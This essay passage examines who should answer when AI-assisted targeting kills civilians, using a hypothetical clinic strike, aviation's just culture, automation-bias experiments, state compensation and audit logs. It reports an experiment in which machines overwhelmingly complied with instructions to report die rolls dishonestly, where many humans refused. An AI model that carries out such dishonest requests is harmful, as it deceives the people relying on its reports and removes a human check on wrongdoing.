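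One objection is that an army could exploit these conditions by keeping its officers rushed and ignorant, then claiming that it would be unfair to name any of them. But someone with authority would have had to rush them or withhold the information, and that person could fairly be held responsible for doing so. The objection therefore applies only to rules that look for one responsible person near the weapon.

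No one person is likely to meet all the conditions for an entire strike. In the clinic case, the officer who saw the image could not slow the queue, and a general with the rank to do so would not have seen the image. A fair rule would therefore name several people in advance, each for a decision they control. The officer would answer for checking the register, the commander for the number of targets in a shift, and the official who approved the software for how well the army had tested it.

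## Sparing operators and charging institutions instead

A rule that names several people in advance still exposes the officer at the screen to punishment. European aviation law protects operators who make honest mistakes so that they will report those mistakes and others can fix the causes. An army that did the same would remove much of the blame concentration. But if nobody else had to answer for the clinic, the families of the dead would face a responsibility gap.

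### Just culture in aviation

This approach is called "just culture". *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* defines it as a culture in which organisations do not punish people for acts and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

Just culture limits the punishment of operators so that they will report mistakes and faults. A mechanic who realises a week later that he fitted the wrong bolt may be the only person who knows. If he could lose his job for admitting it, he has a reason to keep quiet, and the next aircraft may get the same bolt. The Gettysburg's sailors had noticed failures in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft but had not properly reported them. It is not known whether fear of blame was the reason.

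Under Article 16 of the regulation, people lose this protection for wilful misconduct, or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure to take the care the situation evidently required. In the clinic case, an officer who never had access to the hospital register would keep the protection. An officer who disabled a warning about hospitals because it slowed the queue would probably lose it. An officer who had the register open but skipped it out of habit on the 150th building is harder to classify, because this was careless but perhaps not a profound failure.

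The *Just culture declaration* (2018) of the European Transport Workers' Federation calls for internal rules that set out how to judge whether behaviour is unacceptable and who takes part. Such judgements seem difficult in practice. When the European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years, it found that people were submitting more and better reports, but that organisations had trouble applying the just culture provisions.

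Judging operators against their training also draws attention to the people who trained them. By this standard, it would be hard to punish Chief Petty Officer Butler for training the McCain's sailors badly, since he had received only about an hour of instruction himself.

In a just culture, operators receive protection in exchange for candour, and their organisation is supposed to act on what they report. Punishing nobody, as the US military did after the Kabul drone strike, is not enough to make a just culture. The exchange is easier to accept in aviation, where pilots share the danger with their passengers. The people in the clinic had no part in any such exchange, and their families could reasonably regard the operators' protection as impunity.

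### Whether people check less when nobody will blame them

One objection is that an officer who expects no blame will stop opening the register. The experimental evidence on this is mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with the help of an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers made accountable for their performance.

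In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes misled them. Making these pilots accountable, by contrast, did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Telling participants that the system could make errors made them check its recommendations more, but telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not. The responsibility instruction carried no threat of punishment, and Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier flight simulations in which responsibility did reduce automation bias.

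In the experiment described in *Bias in the Loop*, people corrected fewer AI errors when they had to type in the right value as well as flag the wrong one. An army that makes officers write a justification for every rejection, but none for an approval, should expect the extra work to lead them to approve more.

The objection has some force, but less than it first seems to. None of these experiments tested a just culture, in which gross negligence remains punishable and operators must still explain what they did. Without threatening officers, an army could also get them to check the program's output more by telling them its error rate and making the output easy to reject.

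Taking away people's choices seems to weaken their sense of responsibility more clearly. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software limited each person to six, four, two or one of the possible actions, though everyone could also reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, but they did not hold the software's developer more responsible. They rejected that single action in only 22 of 700 decisions, perhaps because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

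People who could choose between two actions felt as responsible as people who could choose among six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by adding "pseudo-choices", options that make no real difference. An army could give its officers a second button to make them feel responsible for strikes they were no better able to judge.

### AI as moral insulation for commanders

If the army spares its operators, preventing mistakes depends more on commanders feeling that a strike is their own decision. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that decision-support software can create a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler similarly fears that commanders will treat a program's output as "moral insulation". Software divides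 a lethal decision into collecting data, classifying it, scoring it and recommending a strike. Each person involved can then feel like a technical contributor, while the commander sees the strike as something the system certified.

An experiment on cheating offers indirect evidence for this. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some people reported their own rolls, while others instructed a machine to report for them. How many behaved honestly depended on how explicit the instructions had to be.

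| How people reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote exact rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Commanders who demand more targets never have to order anyone to bomb more civilians, just as people with the dial never had to tell the machine to lie. The Israeli officer B. said that superiors shouted for more targets and that his team responded by lowering Lavender's threshold.

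The comparison is limited because the participants were reporting die rolls for a few cents, not choosing targets for a superior. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they also asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people to. But about half of the human agents refused requests to cheat as much as possible, while the machines overwhelmingly complied. An army that replaces analysts with software may therefore lose some of the people who would have objected.

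The experiment also gives some support to sparing operators. Although it had no penalty for cheating, 95% of the people who reported their own rolls were honest. They did not need a threat of punishment when the act was plainly theirs. This suggests that letting commanders give vague orders to a machine can be riskier for an army than promising not to punish an officer's honest mistake.

Filler concludes that any accountability gap comes from institutional choices, not from the technology. He argues that commanders who cannot explain when a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. But a commander who rejects a tool that would spare civilians also bears some responsibility for the result, so he does not conclude that commanders should avoid AI.

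### Making the state pay

States already owe compensation for some wartime harm. Reisman, in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, quotes the Hague Convention of 1907, under which a warring party that violates the law must pay "if the case demands". A claim can still be made when software is involved. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, whether a person or a machine carried out the act.

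Proving a violation is difficult. If the army took every feasible precaution and still mistook the clinic for a depot, the strike was probably lawful and the state owes nothing. The families' best argument would be that removing the hospital register was itself a failure to take feasible precautions. Even then, they would probably need their government to bring the claim because, as Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts* explains, this body of law gives individual victims no right to compensation. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the accused state has consented, and in 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in general. Sovereign immunity usually prevents a foreign country's courts from hearing the case.

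In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) draws on accident law to propose that states pay for "war torts", which are serious violations of the law of war, even if no individual committed a crime. For autonomous weapons, Crootof would make states strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. A state could reduce its liability only by showing that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

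One reason for strict liability is that it may be nearly impossible to identify whose carelessness made a complex weapon misfire. Another is that strict liability affects how often a state uses the weapon. Suppose a weapon wrongly hits civilians in 1% of attacks, even with the best possible care. If victims had to prove negligence, the state would owe nothing, however many attacks it carried out. Under strict liability, it would pay for about 10 wrongful attacks in every 1,000, so each additional attack would have an expected cost.

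The 2016 proposal's strict liability would probably not help the clinic families, because an officer approved the strike and the weapon did not choose its own target. In a later article with the same title, Crootof (2022) proposed that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts. The families would then have to show only that the army's strike caused the deaths.

Immunity would remain a problem under both versions, since states would have to agree to a treaty, a tribunal or national laws that let victims sue. Crootof thinks states might agree, because they often object less to paying than to admitting guilt. Between 2001 and the spring of 2007, the United States voluntarily paid about $32 million to civilians or their families in Afghanistan and Iraq.

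A national compensation programme would avoid the need to sue. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) proposes one based on a law from the Second World War, under which employers or the US government compensate contractors injured by the hazards of war. The programme would make similar payments to civilians harmed by a state's military operations. Families would not have to overcome the state's immunity in court, but they would depend on the legislature that funded the strikes to fund the payments too.

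Paying regardless of fault could have unwanted effects. Ronen argues in *Avoid or compensate?* that a rule close to strict liability is likely to disrupt the balance of interests in the law of war. For instance, an army might come to regard compensation as the price of a risky strike. If payments were small, a ministry could find it cheaper to compensate families than to employ enough people to check targets.

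### Duties to test and staff a system

Duties on the people who buy, test and staff a system can take effect before anyone dies. The European Union's AI Act offers a civilian model, though it does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use the systems must assign overseers with the necessary skills.

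Its division of duties has a flaw that an army should not copy. Only the provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, even though the bias also depends on working conditions that the user organisation controls. In the clinic case, a manufacturer could put a warning about the bias on every screen while the commander kept demanding 200 targets a shift.

A military version could require the procurement office to test whether officers catch known mistakes at the speed the army plans to use. An inspector would have to prove only that the office skipped the test, not that this caused a death. The responsible official could then lose the post, or the ministry could withhold payment from the manufacturer. Families would have little chance of enforcing such duties in an American court because of the bar on suing weapon makers over combat deaths. Enforcement would therefore have to come from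 an inspector, the legislature or the terms of the contract.

Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, would have Congress impose a duty after a strike as well. Given credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the Pentagon would have to suspend the system in comparable missions, let independent reviewers examine it and publicly explain its role, without anyone first having to prove fault. Suspension would burden the command that relies on the system, perhaps substantially, since Maven supported nearly all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. That burden would encourage commands to test systems properly, but also to dispute evidence that civilians had died.

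Hudson also describes a House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, which would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and recommendations to attack. The extended policy would cover programs like the one in the clinic case, which Directive 3000.09 appears to leave out.

### Recording what the approver could see

All of these remedies depend on evidence, and the wrong kind of record can make blame concentration worse. If the clinic program's log contains only the officer's name, the time and the word "approved", investigators will find one human decision. A better log would also show

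- the image and confidence score on the officer's screen
- whether the hospital register was available
- how long the officer had and how many targets were waiting
- who had set that pace
- what had happened to officers who rejected targets.

With those details, investigators could tell whether the commander had removed the register or the officer had ignored it.

Nayak and colleagues, writing about cyber weapons, give their highest score for auditing only if a body outside the unit can review the logs. Otherwise the army might delete or classify the entries that embarrass its leaders. Secrecy laws are therefore the main obstacle, and an outside body would need reviewers with clearance to read classified records. A legislature could also give the ministry a reason to keep the record by telling inquiries to presume, if the ministry cannot produce it, that an officer had no means of checking.

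Filler points out that records that let investigators reconstruct what happened do not by themselves make anyone accountable for it. Longo similarly warns that transparency measures may only "demonstrate control on paper". A prompt to confirm that "all checks are complete" could even become evidence against an officer who had no time to do them.

### The clinic strike under four rules

The effect of each rule depends on what went wrong. In one version of the clinic strike, the commander removed the hospital register to save time. In another, the officer had the register open and had enough time to check it, but did not. In a third, everyone took proper care and nobody could reasonably have discovered the error.

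| Rule | Commander removed the register | Officer ignored the register | Everyone took proper care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver liable | Blame concentration: officer punished for the commander's choice | Officer fairly blamed, families unpaid | Scapegoating: officer punished without fault |
| No individual liable | Commander escapes blame, families unpaid | Officer escapes blame, families unpaid | Nobody wrongly blamed, families unpaid |
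| Only the state liable | Families paid, commander escapes blame | Families paid, officer escapes blame | Families paid, nobody wrongly blamed |
| Individuals liable according to control | Commander fairly blamed, families unpaid | Officer fairly blamed, families unpaid | Nobody wrongly blamed, families unpaid |

No single rule works in all three versions, but the last two rules work well together. The state would pay the families every time, and individuals would answer for whatever they controlled. The third version would still have a responsibility gap, because no rule can make someone deserve blame, but the families would not bear the whole loss from an accident that the army's operations had caused.

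The table also helps explain when protecting operators again leaves nobody responsible. Suppose an inquiry into the first version assigns a tenth of the blame to the officer, six tenths to the commander and three tenths to the office that bought the software. These numbers are only an illustration, since blame does not divide so neatly.

If the army will punish only the people on shift, it can make the officer bear the full penalty, including for the nine tenths of the blame that belongs to others, or it can limit the penalty to the officer's own tenth and leave the rest unanswered. Any penalty in between is still partly unfair to the officer and still leaves some blame unanswered. The army can avoid this trade-off if it can also penalise those outside the unit that carried out the strike, namely the commander and the procurement office, for their shares.

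It does not arise in the third version either, because punishing a blameless officer would leave the responsibility gap unfilled.

Real inquiries can lead to punishment for senior officers as well as operators. The US military disciplined a two-star general as well as the gunship's crew after Kunduz, but Iran imprisoned the battery commander who shot down Flight 752 and left its senior commanders in place.

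Holding commanders responsible gives them a reason to conceal their mistakes, just as it does mechanics, because they could lose their posts. Just culture should therefore protect commanders' honest mistakes too. But the case for offering protection in exchange for candour is weaker when people made their decisions over weeks and in writing. Investigators may need a sailor's own account to learn what happened on the bridge in the middle of the night, whereas they can learn from orders, budgets and emails who removed a register.

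### When the state pays and nobody answers

Someone could still object that an army would do only the easier half of this combination, paying the families but never looking for the people at fault. This is roughly what happened after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. The United States offered compensation within days and eventually paid it, but punished nobody and never admitted fault.

An army that pays compensation can still legally hold individuals responsible. Crootof notes that the same act could be both a war tort and a war crime, and the treaty text that Nayak and colleagues propose would allow the prosecution of commanders. In a 2026 article, Crootof adds that a duty to compensate could give institutions a lasting reason to prevent accidents, and that careless leaders would find this incentive harder to undermine. Hegseth could not have cancelled a debt owed under a treaty as easily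 as he cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff.

However, families would win most easily under strict liability, which also requires the least investigation into what happened. They would only have to show that the army bombed the clinic and that their relatives died there. The ministry could pay at once, and nobody would ask about the register. Taxpayers would fund the payment, so the commander would lose nothing.

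States could reduce this problem by requiring an explanation as well as payment. The law of state responsibility already provides for "satisfaction", which can mean acknowledging the violation or formally apologising, and for guarantees that the violation will not be repeated. A compensation tribunal could go further and require a senior official to explain the cause in person and answer questions. The ministry could also take the money from the budget of the command or office whose decision led to the deaths, which would give its leaders a reason to find out what went wrong.

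These measures would make an institution answer for the strike, but the official at the hearing might have had no part in it. An inquiry with the power to question people outside the officer's unit would still be needed to establish that a particular commander removed the register and to decide what should follow.
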